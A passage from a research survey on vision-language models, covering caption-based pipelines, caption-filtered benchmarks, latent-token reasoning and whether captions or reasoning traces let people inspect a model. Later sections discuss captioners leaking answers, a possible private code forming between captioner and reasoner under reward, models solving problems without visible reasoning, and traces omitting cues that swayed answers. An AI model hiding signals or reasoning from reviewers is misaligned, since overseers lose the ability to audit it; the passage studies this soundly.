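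Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the VLM with a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on 100 questions from each of the five datasets in the benchmark. On four of them, adding the reasoner, Qwen3.5-122B, changed Gemini's accuracy by between −4.2 and +4.9 points, with an average close to zero. On the fifth, a set of charts, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 68.6%. The reasoner mainly compensated for an unusual weakness in this VLM, since an older Gemini model scored 61.6% on the same charts without the reasoner and 67.0% with it. The questions were ones that had confused InternVL, so they were not chosen to be difficult for Gemini.

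### Captions in training, images in use

*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (September 2025) argues against training VLMs on captions instead of images, though its first experiment seems to favour captions. The researchers gave a text-only reasoner about 39,000 mostly mathematical questions, with captions from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was 66.1% with the 3-billion-parameter captioner, 70.4% with 7 billion, 75.1% with 32 billion and 75.3% with 72 billion.

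The researchers conclude that good captions can be effective substitutes for images. But they did not measure accuracy with the images themselves, so the results don't show how much accuracy drops when captions replace them. They also did not measure accuracy with the questions alone, and some of the questions may be answerable without a picture.

They give two reasons not to drop images in training. Training on text cannot update a VLM's image encoder, because no signal passes through it, and a model that never has to use images gets no practice at using them. In their analysis, more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes on MathVista were perception errors, so practice using images is what the model needs most.

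They therefore used captions as a guide during training. The model answers from the image, and the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each word of the answer when given the image with those it assigns when given the caption. The method penalises large differences and gives more weight to correct answers on which the two sets of probabilities agree. The finished model receives only the image. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for the same kind of training without captions. Even with the model's own captions as the guide, the average reached 56.0%. On MathVista, perception errors fell from about 158 to 121, though these counts depend on how GPT-5, a language model, classified the errors.

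*From Seeing to Thinking* (May 2026) also supports separating perception and reasoning only during training. It trained VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters on perception, then on reasoning from text, and then on reasoning from images. These models did better than models trained on all three at once, and their reasoning was shorter. For the perception stage, rewarding correct answers worked better than training the model to imitate captions.

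### Whether the advantage lasts

Most of the leads described above came from pipelines that paired a weak or mid-sized VLM with a better text-only reasoner, or from comparisons of several steps of work with a single attempt. Frontier models now combine strong reasoning with strong vision, which removes much of the advantage of adding a separate reasoner. The September 2026 survey *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* found that strong perception had become common among these models. All six that it tested matched or exceeded the human score on visual mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra reached human level on two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The survey found more uneven progress on visual and spatial reasoning in general, so a good description may still help on some tasks.

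Competition teams still write out what is in the image. SeePhys Pro, the successor to the SeePhys contest, presents the same physics problems at five levels of visual complexity, the last of which uses photographs. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes the winning entry from July, which extracted visual information and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro debate the answers. The win is weak evidence for the value of extraction alone, because even without extraction, three strong models working together would probably beat any one of them.

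*DominoBench* (November 2026) offers a closer comparison with recent models. It tests multi-step physical reasoning from still images, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 38 problems in an image mode and a text mode, under four conditions. Averaged over the conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 48.8% of problems exactly right in both modes, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 51.8% exactly right with images and 45.8% with text. With so few problems, each individual score has a standard error of about eight points, so the six-point difference could be chance. Neither model did better with text overall, although both did in the condition where scores were highest. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra took the test only with images.

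## Tasks that resist description, and intermediate steps that are not text

A model can answer many popular benchmark questions from a good caption alone. Some researchers remove those questions to see how models do on the rest. Others argue that when a caption is not enough, a model should work partly in pictures or vectors instead of words.

### Removing what a caption can answer

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws on nine existing datasets for its benchmark. For each question, a strong VLM wrote a detailed, question-aware caption after being told to describe only what is visible and not to answer the question. A reasoner then tried to answer five times from the caption and the question, without the image. If it was right at least three times, the researchers dropped the question. They also rewrote most multiple-choice questions so that models could not guess from a list.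 The finished set has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?*, had earlier used a stricter filter for their benchmark, EMMA. GPT-4o captioned the images, and three models each tried every question ten times using the captions. They removed a question if any model answered it correctly at least five times. One removed question asks whether the function in a picture is even or odd. A model needs the picture to answer it, but the picture includes the function's formula, which a caption can copy.

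The thresholds strongly affect how often a question is removed. Suppose a reasoner has a 40% chance per attempt of answering a question correctly from the caption. See2Think's rule removes that question 32% of the time. EMMA's rule removes it 75% of the time if all three models have the same chance and every attempt is independent. Under the same assumptions, EMMA's rule also removes 22% of four-option questions on which all three models are only guessing.

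Only 80 physics questions from three benchmarks and 20 chemistry questions from two passed EMMA's filter. Hao and colleagues had to collect or write 1,796 of EMMA's 2,788 questions themselves.

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) uses VisReason, 1,505 questions chosen by hand from websites and Chinese civil service exams. The researchers did not use captions to filter the questions, but they did test what happened when captions replaced the images. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell by 48.12% on VisReason and by less than 6.35% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista. The 48.12% must be relative to the original score, a loss of about 11 points, because the reasoning version of this model scored only 22.1% with the images.

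### What remains, and how models score

EMMA's maths questions require models to imagine solids from other angles, transform flat shapes, trace paths, count objects in several steps and continue patterns. One of its physics questions asks for the direction of the net force on an electric charge, which a person would find by drawing an arrow for each force and adding them up. GPT-4o correctly stated that like charges repel but got the direction of the repulsion wrong. In January 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 45.75% on a sample of 400 EMMA questions, while human experts scored 77.75%.

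Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent on part of See2Think for models that reason in text from the original image.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 81 | 84 | 30 |
| Spatial puzzles | 69 | 74 | 20 |
| Abstract patterns | 40 | 55 | 31 |
| Chemistry | 26 | 15 | 20 |
| Object attributes in 3D scenes | 59 | 94 | 69 |
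| Combined relations in 3D scenes | 46 | 61 | 51 |
| Robot manipulation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All 12 categories | 50.2 | 57.0 | 38.7 |

On VisReason, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5% and people scored 71.4%. The model came close to people at working out where a photograph was taken (76.0% against 80.0%) but not at 3D spatial reasoning (43.9% against 71.6%). At spotting differences between two pictures, it scored 4.8% and people scored 77.4%. That task requires drawing a box around each difference, and a box counts only if it overlaps closely with the correct one, so a model can detect a difference and still get no credit. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average by 1.1 points and helped little or not at all with spotting differences, counting patterns and 3D reasoning.

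A question can survive a caption filter even if a caption could contain everything needed to answer it. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 94% of See2Think's questions about object attributes, which come from CLEVR. A list of each solid's shape, size, colour, material and position would describe a CLEVR scene almost completely. These questions must have survived because the captioner left something out or got it wrong, or because the reasoner made mistakes. With a better captioner, the filter would have removed many of them. EMMA's filter likewise depended on the captions GPT-4o could write at the time.

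Questions can also pass the filter because they are hard for reasons unrelated to captions. See2Think's robot manipulation questions accept only the robot's next command, and no model got more than a few of them right even with the image. CaptionQA's large losses on robot scenes are better evidence that such scenes are hard to describe. A more precise filter would keep only questions that the same reasoner can answer from the image but not from the caption.

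### Drawings and crops

People often solve such problems by drawing an extra line on a figure or looking closely at one part of it. A model can similarly crop or mark the image and then read the result as a new picture.

Yan and colleagues tested this by letting models request edits such as highlights, lines and crops from a separate image editor. They compared four conditions: reasoning in text alone, requesting edits that the editor never made, receiving the edited images, and receiving images with deliberately false edits. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

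| Model | Text only | Edits requested but not made | Edited images | Falsified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with edited images than with text alone, by 0.3 points. GPT-5.5's geometry score fell from 81% to 46%. It fell to 60% even when the model requested edits and got none, so the change of instructions probably caused part of the loss.

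Poor editing is another possible cause. A judge model gave the requests an average of at least 0.96 out of 1 for relevance, but gave the editor only about 0.6 for carrying them out faithfully. However, even edits with full marks changed accuracy by only −1.2 to +0.9 points, depending on the type of task, compared with leaving the same kind of request unfulfilled. Falsified images lowered accuracy on 3D scenes by an average of about 14 points compared with ordinary edits, so the models did use the pictures.

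Crops have produced better results when the problem is a small detail in a large photograph. DeepEyes, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that learned to zoom in on parts of an image, scored 90.0% on V\*, a set of 191 questions about such details. The original model scored 76.4%.

### Reasoning in vectors

Latent tokens are vectors that a model produces as intermediate steps and never turns into words. Normally, a language model uses its final internal vector to choose a word, then takes that word's embedding as its next input. In latent mode, it skips that choice and uses the vector itself as its next input. After a fixed number of steps, often between 6 and 12, it goes back to writing text.

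Researchers usually train these models with a helper image for each problem, such as a crop of the relevant area. An encoder converts the helper image into target vectors, and training reduces this total:

error on the text + γ × average distance between latent tokens and targets

The number γ sets the weight of the second part. In theory, latent tokens could hold shapes and positions that are hard to describe, and the model would not have to spend time writing them out.

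Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested whether models use their latent tokens. They replaced all the latent tokens in Monet, a latent-token version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with copies of a single vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. They also gave the model Monet's latent tokens without the image and asked 30 new questions about the same parts of the pictures. It did worse than a model guessing from the questions alone, though Monet answered 77% correctly with the image.

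Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found the same in four models, including Monet. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For every model and on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two points of normal. In one model, LVR, setting all the latent tokens to zero raised accuracy on a visual perception benchmark from 68% to 76%.

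Bad latent tokens alone can't explain this, because supplying the correct target vectors raised accuracy by only 0 to 4 points, and skipping the latent tokens sometimes worked just as well. The researchers blame the training data. A crop contains only what is already in the original image, so training on crops does little to teach a model to use compressed versions of them.

Some of the benefit of latent training may come from how the model spreads its attention over the image. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examined V\* questions that models had answered correctly only with latent tokens. Without the tokens, changing only how the models spread their attention over the image while answering restored 36% to 47% of the correct answers. Attention copied from the latent steps had no reliable advantage over equally concentrated attention on random places, so the tokens' visual content may have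 mattered little.

### The same training in words

Li and colleagues then built a text-based alternative called CapImagine from Monet's training data. A small VLM described what each helper image showed, such as the contents of a crop or a value marked in a chart. These descriptions replaced the helper images in the worked solutions. The researchers also removed examples with wrong or ambiguous answers, which cut the data from about 125,000 examples to 17,000. The finished model receives the original image and writes its intermediate observations as text.

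The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the first three benchmarks use high-resolution images.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Monet, trained on the 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | – |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
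| CapImagine without descriptions | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| DeepEyes | 90.0 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 53.2 |

CapImagine beat Monet on all four benchmarks, but the descriptions account for only part of its lead. A version trained on the same solutions, with a meaningless placeholder replacing each description, matched or beat Monet on three of the four. The descriptions added 3.2 points on V\*, or six questions, and nothing on HR-Bench 4K. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, most of the lead came from better data. Li and colleagues reported results from the best version of CapImagine saved during training, which may slightly inflate its scores.

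CapImagine's answers depend on the text it writes. When another model rewrote its observations to support a wrong answer, its accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This is a harsher test than the one Monet passed, because Monet's replacement vectors did not favor any answer.

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, also used helper images only in training. They first trained a teacher, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on solutions with a picture at each step. A student then learned to write the same solutions from the original image alone, by reducing this total:

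error on the text + 0.1 × gap between the teacher's and student's word probabilities

On four kinds of puzzle, including Tetris shapes and visual search, the student averaged 75.5%, the teacher 61.2% and the original model 57.6%. The teacher was at a disadvantage because it had learned with step-by-step pictures but was tested without them. Two latent-token models averaged only 33%, but they had different training and did far worse than the original model, so their scores are weak evidence against latent tokens in general.

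Results on a broader set of benchmarks show that most of the student's improvement came from better use of the original image rather than from the text. The original model averaged 57.8%. Training on the written solutions alone lowered this to 56.2%, and matching the teacher's word probabilities brought it to 57.1%. The average reached 61.8% only when the researchers also trained the student to attend to the parts of the image that the teacher's helper pictures had shown.

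### Words or vectors between two models

Latent vectors can also replace the caption that passes from one model to another. In *Latent-Lens*, Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026) paired a 256-million-parameter VLM with a 500-million-parameter text-only language model. In the text version, the VLM's written response went into the language model's prompt. In the latent version, they averaged the VLM's internal vectors separately over its early, middle and late layers. A small trained network then converted the three averages into vectors that the language model could take as input alongside its word embeddings. The language model received the same amount of extra training in both versions.

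The pair scored 81.0% on CLEVR with vectors and 58.3% with text. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 65.4% with vectors and 61.8% with text, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

The VLM in this comparison was told to answer in a word or short phrase, and its messages averaged about two tokens, so they were hardly captions. The language model seems to have mostly repeated them, since the VLM alone scored 58.6% on CLEVR. When the researchers asked the VLM for one or two sentences of relevant visual evidence instead, the text version's score rose to 69.5% on CLEVR but fell to 58.2% on GQA. The vector version still scored about 11 points higher on CLEVR and 7 points higher on GQA.

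The VLM had read the question before producing the vectors, and a simple classifier could pick the right answer from the late-layer vectors 70% of the time on CLEVR. Some of the advantage may therefore come from passing on a better answer rather than a fuller description of the scene. The latent version was also faster, at 0.8 seconds per answer against 2.1, but Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that its messages are harder to inspect and audit than text.

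### The price of readable text

For the 7-billion-parameter models in these tests, writing out intermediate steps was no less accurate than using latent tokens. It also took little extra time, since CapImagine was about as fast as Monet and nearly twice as fast as DeepEyes. Text scored 4 points lower than DeepEyes's crops on V\* and 1 to 2 points lower on HR-Bench, but 1.6 points higher on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The clearest disadvantage of text was in Latent-Lens, whose models are far smaller than those in most caption pipelines.

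Latent tokens might work better if training gave models a reason to use them. Viveiros and colleagues tested this with Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation, then has to choose the picture that shows another shape after the same rotation. A helper image demonstrates the rotation, a step the model would otherwise have to work out. The model scored 86% with correct latent tokens and 26%, about the same as guessing, with random noise in their place, so it had learned to rely on them. But it scored only 33% with latent tokens it produced itself, which were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next. The researchers did not test written descriptions of the rotation, so the result shows that latent tokens can help but not that words would fail.

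Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, forced Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use its latent vectors. The model combines the image and question in its lower layers, then updates the question's vectors several times while rereading the image. Before the model answers, the system discards all other information from the image. The system scored 81.2% on V\*, but 14.0% when the researchers swapped in the final vectors from a different example. Other latent-token models scored at most 39.8% after retraining under the same restriction.

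This shows that latent vectors can carry what a model needs from an image, but not that they improve its reasoning much. The original model scored 79.6% with full access to the image, so the new system answered only three more questions correctly. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, it scored 4 points lower than the original.

The success of written steps doesn't show that a caption could replace the image. CapImagine and the student model both have the original image while they write and answer, so they can use details that they never write down, which a caption-only reasoner cannot do.

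## Making the caption the only route from image to answer

The best argument that captions make a system easier to inspect depends on giving the reasoner only the caption, not the image. All the reasoner's information about the image is then in text that a person can read. This caption-only design, called a text bottleneck, loses accuracy on some tasks.

### Tracing one wrong answer

An example in *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system could answer a question from a caption alone. The image is a computer-generated scene, and the question is how many objects remain after removing all big grey matte things and all small metallic cylinders. The caption lists eight objects: a large gold metallic cube, a large yellow metallic sphere, a small grey metallic sphere, a small yellow metallic cube, a large grey matte cube, and three small cylinders, which are green metallic,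 purple metallic and brown matte. Removing the grey matte cube and the two metallic cylinders leaves five objects, and the system answered 5.

Suppose the captioner had called the brown cylinder metallic and the system had answered 4. A reviewer can work out that 4 is the right answer for that caption, so the mistake must be in the caption. The reviewer compares the caption with the picture, sees that the cylinder is matte, changes "metallic" to "matte" and runs the reasoner again. If it now answers 5, the wrong word caused the error, but if it gives some other answer, the reasoner has made a mistake as well.

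If the system had answered 6 from the correct caption, the reviewer could find the reasoning error without the picture, because 6 does not follow from the list.

This is harder when a VLM reads the image directly. A reviewer may find and correct a false statement in its reasoning trace, but the model still has the image and may have relied on something the trace leaves out. Miao and colleagues' finished system has the same problem. Its reasoner receives the image along with the caption, so editing the caption might not change the answer.

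Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of error experimentally. One of their tests, ACRE, shows which combinations of objects make a board light up, and the model has to predict what new combinations will do. LLaVA-1.5, an early open VLM, scored 22.0% from the images and 34.5% when it first described each image separately. With GPT-4o's descriptions in place of its own, it scored 82.5%.

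The researchers also sorted the errors on 50 tasks by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 used its own descriptions, 25 of its 32 errors came from perception. When it used GPT-4o's descriptions, it made nine errors, all in reasoning. The perception errors disappeared with the better captions, which suggests that the researchers had sorted them correctly.

The reasoner still had the images, so this was not a strict bottleneck. Wang and colleagues also sorted LLaVA-1.5's errors without separate descriptions, by reading its reasoning traces. So a reviewer can often tell the two kinds of error apart without a bottleneck, but only by assuming that the model used the image as its trace describes.

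Correcting one error can also reveal another. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When GPT-4o described the images in a set of grid puzzles before solving them, its perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Earlier misreadings had probably hidden some of those reasoning errors. A reviewer who corrects a caption therefore needs to run the reasoner again.

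In practice, the reviewer will usually need the picture too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. The model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion in only 6% of them. In the rest, it misread something in the scene or missed something the scene implied. A caption from such a model could be wrong or incomplete, and the text would not show it.

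### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The idea of making a model predict from a human-readable intermediate layer is older than caption pipelines. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, classify an image in two stages. The first network estimates whether each concept on a list, such as "red breast" or "hooked bill", is present in the image. The second predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates, correct one, and see whether the prediction changes.

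However, the estimates may not mean what their names suggest. Leakage is information that reaches the answer through a bottleneck without being part of the bottleneck's readable meaning. (It is unrelated to benchmark leakage.) In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) explain that leakage mainly affects "soft" bottlenecks, which pass on probabilities.

For example, if the two networks train together, the concept network might learn to output a "red breast" probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A person would read both numbers as "almost certainly a red breast", but the second network could use the difference to identify the species. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit, while a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

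"Hard" bottlenecks pass on only yes or no. Training the two networks separately as well makes leakage much less likely, but accuracy falls significantly.

### A bottleneck made of captions

Cagliyan and colleagues replaced the list of concepts with ordinary captions. Their system classifies an image in four steps:

1. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM that the researchers do not train any further, writes five captions. Its instructions list attributes to cover, such as colour, shape and texture, and discourage it from naming the object.
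2. A program removes any class names that remain, along with the names of broader groups, and replaces them with a generic term such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a small text model trained on such captions, scores every class for each caption. It never receives the image.
4. The system averages the scores over the five captions and chooses the class with the highest average.

The ImageNet experiment, which covers 1,000 classes, used three captions per image from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. The table compares the system's percentage accuracy with that of two concept bottleneck models that process the image itself.

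| Dataset | Captions only | PS-CBM | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday categories) | 96.4 | 89.8 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday categories) | 81.1 | 72.1 | 86.2 |
| CUB (200 kinds of bird) | 76.9 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 93.7 | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) | 84.2 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 73.9 | 74.0 | 83.7 |

The captions did better than PS-CBM on four datasets and about as well on ImageNet, but scored nearly 14 points lower on the flowers dataset. HybridCBM, which has a stronger image encoder than PS-CBM, beat the captions on every dataset except the food one.

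These figures don't reliably show how much switching to text lowers accuracy, because each system uses a different model to process the image. A better baseline would be the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B when it chooses a class directly from the image. The score on flowers may be low because the differences between similar flowers are hard to describe in words, or only because a 2-billion-parameter captioner misses them.

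### Inserting a phrase

Cagliyan and colleagues also worked out which phrases the classifier relies on. They deleted a phrase from a caption and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. They then grouped similar phrases and ranked them for each class.

To test whether editing a caption changes the result, researchers took images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong. They added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption and reran the same classifier. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

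The gains of 12 to 14 points show that the classifier depends on the text and that a person can change its answer by changing the text. A reviewer who wants to correct a caption and rerun the system needs this property. But the researchers chose each phrase by looking up the right answer, so it was a strong hint that would probably have raised accuracy whether or not it was true of the picture. Even with the hint, the classifier got 44.5% of the bird images wrong.

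The experiment also reveals nothing about why the captioner wrote the original caption.

### Whether captions are free of leakage

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free "by construction", which is partly justified. The classifier receives no pixels or image features. The captioner does not learn from the classifier's errors, so training cannot teach it to encode extra information for the classifier.

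Yet the captioner has already learned a lot about birds and flowers. It might recognise a cardinal and mention the red crest and black face that cardinals usually have, even if the face is hidden in the photograph. The program would remove the word "cardinal" but leave the features, and a reader would mistake these recalled features for observations. Such a caption might well help the classifier, so high accuracy is no evidence that the captions describe what is visible.

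The researchers' main check on the phrases does not settle this either. GPT-3.5 judged that 92% of the phrases for birds were associated with the right species, but a recalled feature would also pass, because it is true of the species. A better check would test whether each phrase is true of the particular image, as Cagliyan and colleagues did by hand for a few bird photographs.

The classifier could also learn from wording that a reader would ignore. If the captioner names common birds more readily than rare ones, the program will write "the object" more often in captions of common birds, and RoBERTa could use that as a clue. The phrase-insertion test cannot detect this, but having another model paraphrase the captions could. If accuracy fell a lot although the meaning stayed the same, the classifier must have been using something other than the meaning.

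A person can therefore read everything the captioner passes on, but still cannot see how it produced those words from the image.

### Captioners that solve the problem

The captioner in this system is at least not given the question, whereas a question-aware captioner may simply put the answer in the caption.

Miao and colleagues call this "answer shortcutting". In their method, one VLM learns two roles. As the captioner, it describes what the image shows that is relevant to the question. As the reasoner, it answers with the help of that description. During training it writes four captions for each question and several answers for each caption. The reward for a caption is:

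reward = (1 − leak) × share of its answers that are correct

Here leak is 1 if another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges that the caption gives away the answer, and 0 otherwise. A caption judged to give away the answer therefore earns nothing, even if every answer is correct.

Training without this check lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks by only 0.95 points, from 49.6% to 48.7%, and about four-fifths of the loss came from one benchmark, WeMath. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the eight. How often captions gave away the answer matters more for inspection than the change in accuracy, but Miao and colleagues do not report it, with or without the check.

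Gou and colleagues trained their captioner by reward, with and without a penalty for skipping the description. Without the penalty, the share of outputs containing a valid caption fell rapidly during training. With it, the share stayed above 95% for the first 150 steps. Final accuracy differed by one point (52.2% against 53.2%), so the penalty greatly affected how often people had a valid caption to inspect but had little effect on accuracy.

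Even the 95% may be too reassuring, because the captioner itself judged whether each output contained a caption, and a description followed by a complete solution could pass. Gou and colleagues suspect that something like this happened when they used a weaker reasoner in training. The weaker reasoner seemed to encourage overlong captions, some with incorrect solutions.

A question-aware caption may also contain details that come from the question instead of the picture. *Teaching What to Look For* (2026) measured how much of a video caption's content can come from questions. The researchers asked a text-only model to caption each video from a set of questions about it, without seeing the video. They scored the captions with F1, which combines the share of true details that a caption includes with the share of its details that are true.

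With ordinary questions, these blind captions scored 20.8 for actions and 14.9 for objects, while a model that watched the video scored 48.7 and 55.8. When the wording of the questions gave away the most, the blind captions scored 52.7 and 52.9, about as well as the model that had watched the video. The same test would work for still images by comparing a question-aware caption with one that a text-only model writes from the question alone.

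Question-blind captions avoid both problems, but they are more likely to omit the detail that the question is about.

### Captions trained for reward

Reinforcement learning can also change how a captioner writes, and the direction of the change depends on the reward. *CapRL++* (2026) describes rewarding captions that support correct answers to multiple-choice questions, with a length penalty because the captioner could otherwise pad its text to cover more of the possible answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found the opposite effect when the reward was a single overall score. Captions became short and avoided claims that might be wrong. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordiness and severe hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

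A reader may notice that a caption is too long or too vague, but would find it much harder to notice that words in a normal-sounding caption have come to mean something else to the reasoner. For example, "slightly to the left" might become a signal for option B. A reward that depends only on correct answers would not prevent this. None of the results described here shows such a code, but none of the experiments tested for one directly.

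Gou and colleagues' results are some evidence against a private code between the captioner and its reasoner. They trained the captioner with one reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and then paired it with others, including stronger ones. The gain from training carried over to these reasoners, which probably would not have happened if it had depended on a private code.

The risk is greater in Miao and colleagues' method, because the captioner and the reasoner are the same model and learn together. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing in the training objective keeps the captions close to their earlier style. Using a fixed model to judge how useful the captions are is one safeguard against private meanings, but average accuracy was 1.4 points lower when they did this.

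Miao and colleagues compared their reward with caption-quality ratings from an outside model, GPT-5.5. It rated four captions for each of 200 questions on a scale from 1 (wrong or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate and comprehensive). Within each question, the correlation between the ratings and the rewards was 0.51, and both ranked a pair of captions in the same order 73.5% of the time. The reward is therefore generally higher for more informative captions, but a less informative one often scores higher.

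Researchers have measured the length of trained captions, their rated quality and their usefulness to other reasoners, but have not shown that people and reasoners take the same meaning from them. The paraphrase test would also help check this, especially if people wrote the paraphrases.

### A description that is sufficient but may not be used

A weaker approach trains a VLM to write a description good enough to replace the image, but still gives it the image in normal use. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with two passes during training. In the first, the model receives the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, the same model receives only the question and its own description. If it answers correctly again, the description earns a reward. In normal use there is no second pass, so the model has the image throughout.

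Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks with this method, compared with 50.7% when trained on the same data with a reward for the answer alone.

Li and colleagues call a description faithful if the model can answer correctly from it. This test shows only that the description is sufficient for answering. In a stricter sense, an explanation is faithful only if it reflects what produced the answer. A model could answer from the pixels, or from a guess, and still write a description that happens to support the answer. A description that states the answer outright would also earn the reward.

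They also report a "language shortcut rate", the share of all responses that give the right answer despite an insufficient description. To test whether a description is sufficient, they have Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer the question from it. The reported average rate was 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 9.4% and 10.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

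The differences are small, and the larger model may not have improved at all. The plain average of the seven benchmark figures for the 7-billion-parameter model is 8.7% with or without the reward. The published averages may give more weight to larger benchmarks, in which case the apparent improvement depends on the weighting. The model answered about half the questions correctly, so between a sixth and a fifth of its correct answers came with a description insufficient to support them.

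Once the reasoner has the image, there is no simple way to tell how much it uses the caption. Miao and colleagues found that a reasoner given both the image and the caption too early in training tended to ignore the caption, so they withheld the image for the first 40 of 200 steps. In trained models, a caption can also have too much influence. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* reports that adding a caption drew the model's attention away from the image. Attention to the object being asked about fell most when the question was about a detail.

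### Evidence without the reasoning

Without the image, the reasoner can get visual evidence only from the caption, but it may not show how it used that evidence. It could receive the list of eight objects and write only "5". It might also ignore the caption and answer from general knowledge, which a reviewer can check for by rerunning the reasoner without the caption.

Models can do a lot of work without writing it down. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a VLM that normally writes long reasoning traces, on 1,000 questions. It could answer 36.7% correctly without the written reasoning, and 32.1% with neither a written description nor written reasoning. Some of these questions may need little reasoning.

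They then trained models to leave out steps by giving a larger reward for correct answers in shorter formats. On MMMU, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with an average of 129 tokens per response, while the Thinking model of the same size scored 58.3% with 1,332. The shorter responses took less compute and were slightly more accurate, but they gave a reviewer much less to read.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

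How much this matters depends on the problem. Anyone can count the objects in a list and confirm that five are left. But if a reasoner gives only a final number for a difficult physics problem, a reviewer would have to solve the problem to check the number, even with a perfect caption.

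## What the written reasoning of image-reading models reveals

Many VLMs that read the image directly write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the answer, and the trace often describes the picture. If the trace reliably showed what the model took from the picture, people could inspect the model's reasoning as easily as a caption-only pipeline's, without a separate caption. Researchers test the trace's reliability by adding something to the input that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the trace mentions the addition.

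### Cues that traces leave out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, started with 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. A red box marks one object and a blue box marks the other. They made two versions of each question by adding an irrelevant cue, which pointed to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. If a model was significantly more accurate when the cue pointed to the right answer, the cue had influenced it.

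The text cues were a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker outline on one box, and which object was on the left.

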